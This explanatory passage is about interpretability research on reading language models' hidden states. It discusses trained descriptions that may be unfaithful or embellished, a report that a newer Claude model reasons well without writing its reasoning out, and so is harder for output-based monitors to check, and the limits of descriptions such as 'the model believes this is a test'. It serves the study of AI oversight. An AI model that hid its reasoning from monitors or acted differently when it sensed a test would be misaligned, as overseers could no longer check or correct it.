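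The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. In principle, it could lead the two copies to use wording that allows a good reconstruction but means something different to a human reader. A description might also include plausible details that the hidden state does not contain, if they do not harm the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their findings about Claude with other methods.

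Anthropic's interest in reading hidden states is partly practical. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may therefore miss more issues. Lindsey considers it more urgent as a result to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

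A written description of a hidden state, such as "the model believes this is a test", can look much more like an explanation than a probe's score does, but it doesn't show that the belief affected the answer. The model might have given the same answer without that belief, and testing this would still require an intervention on the hidden state.
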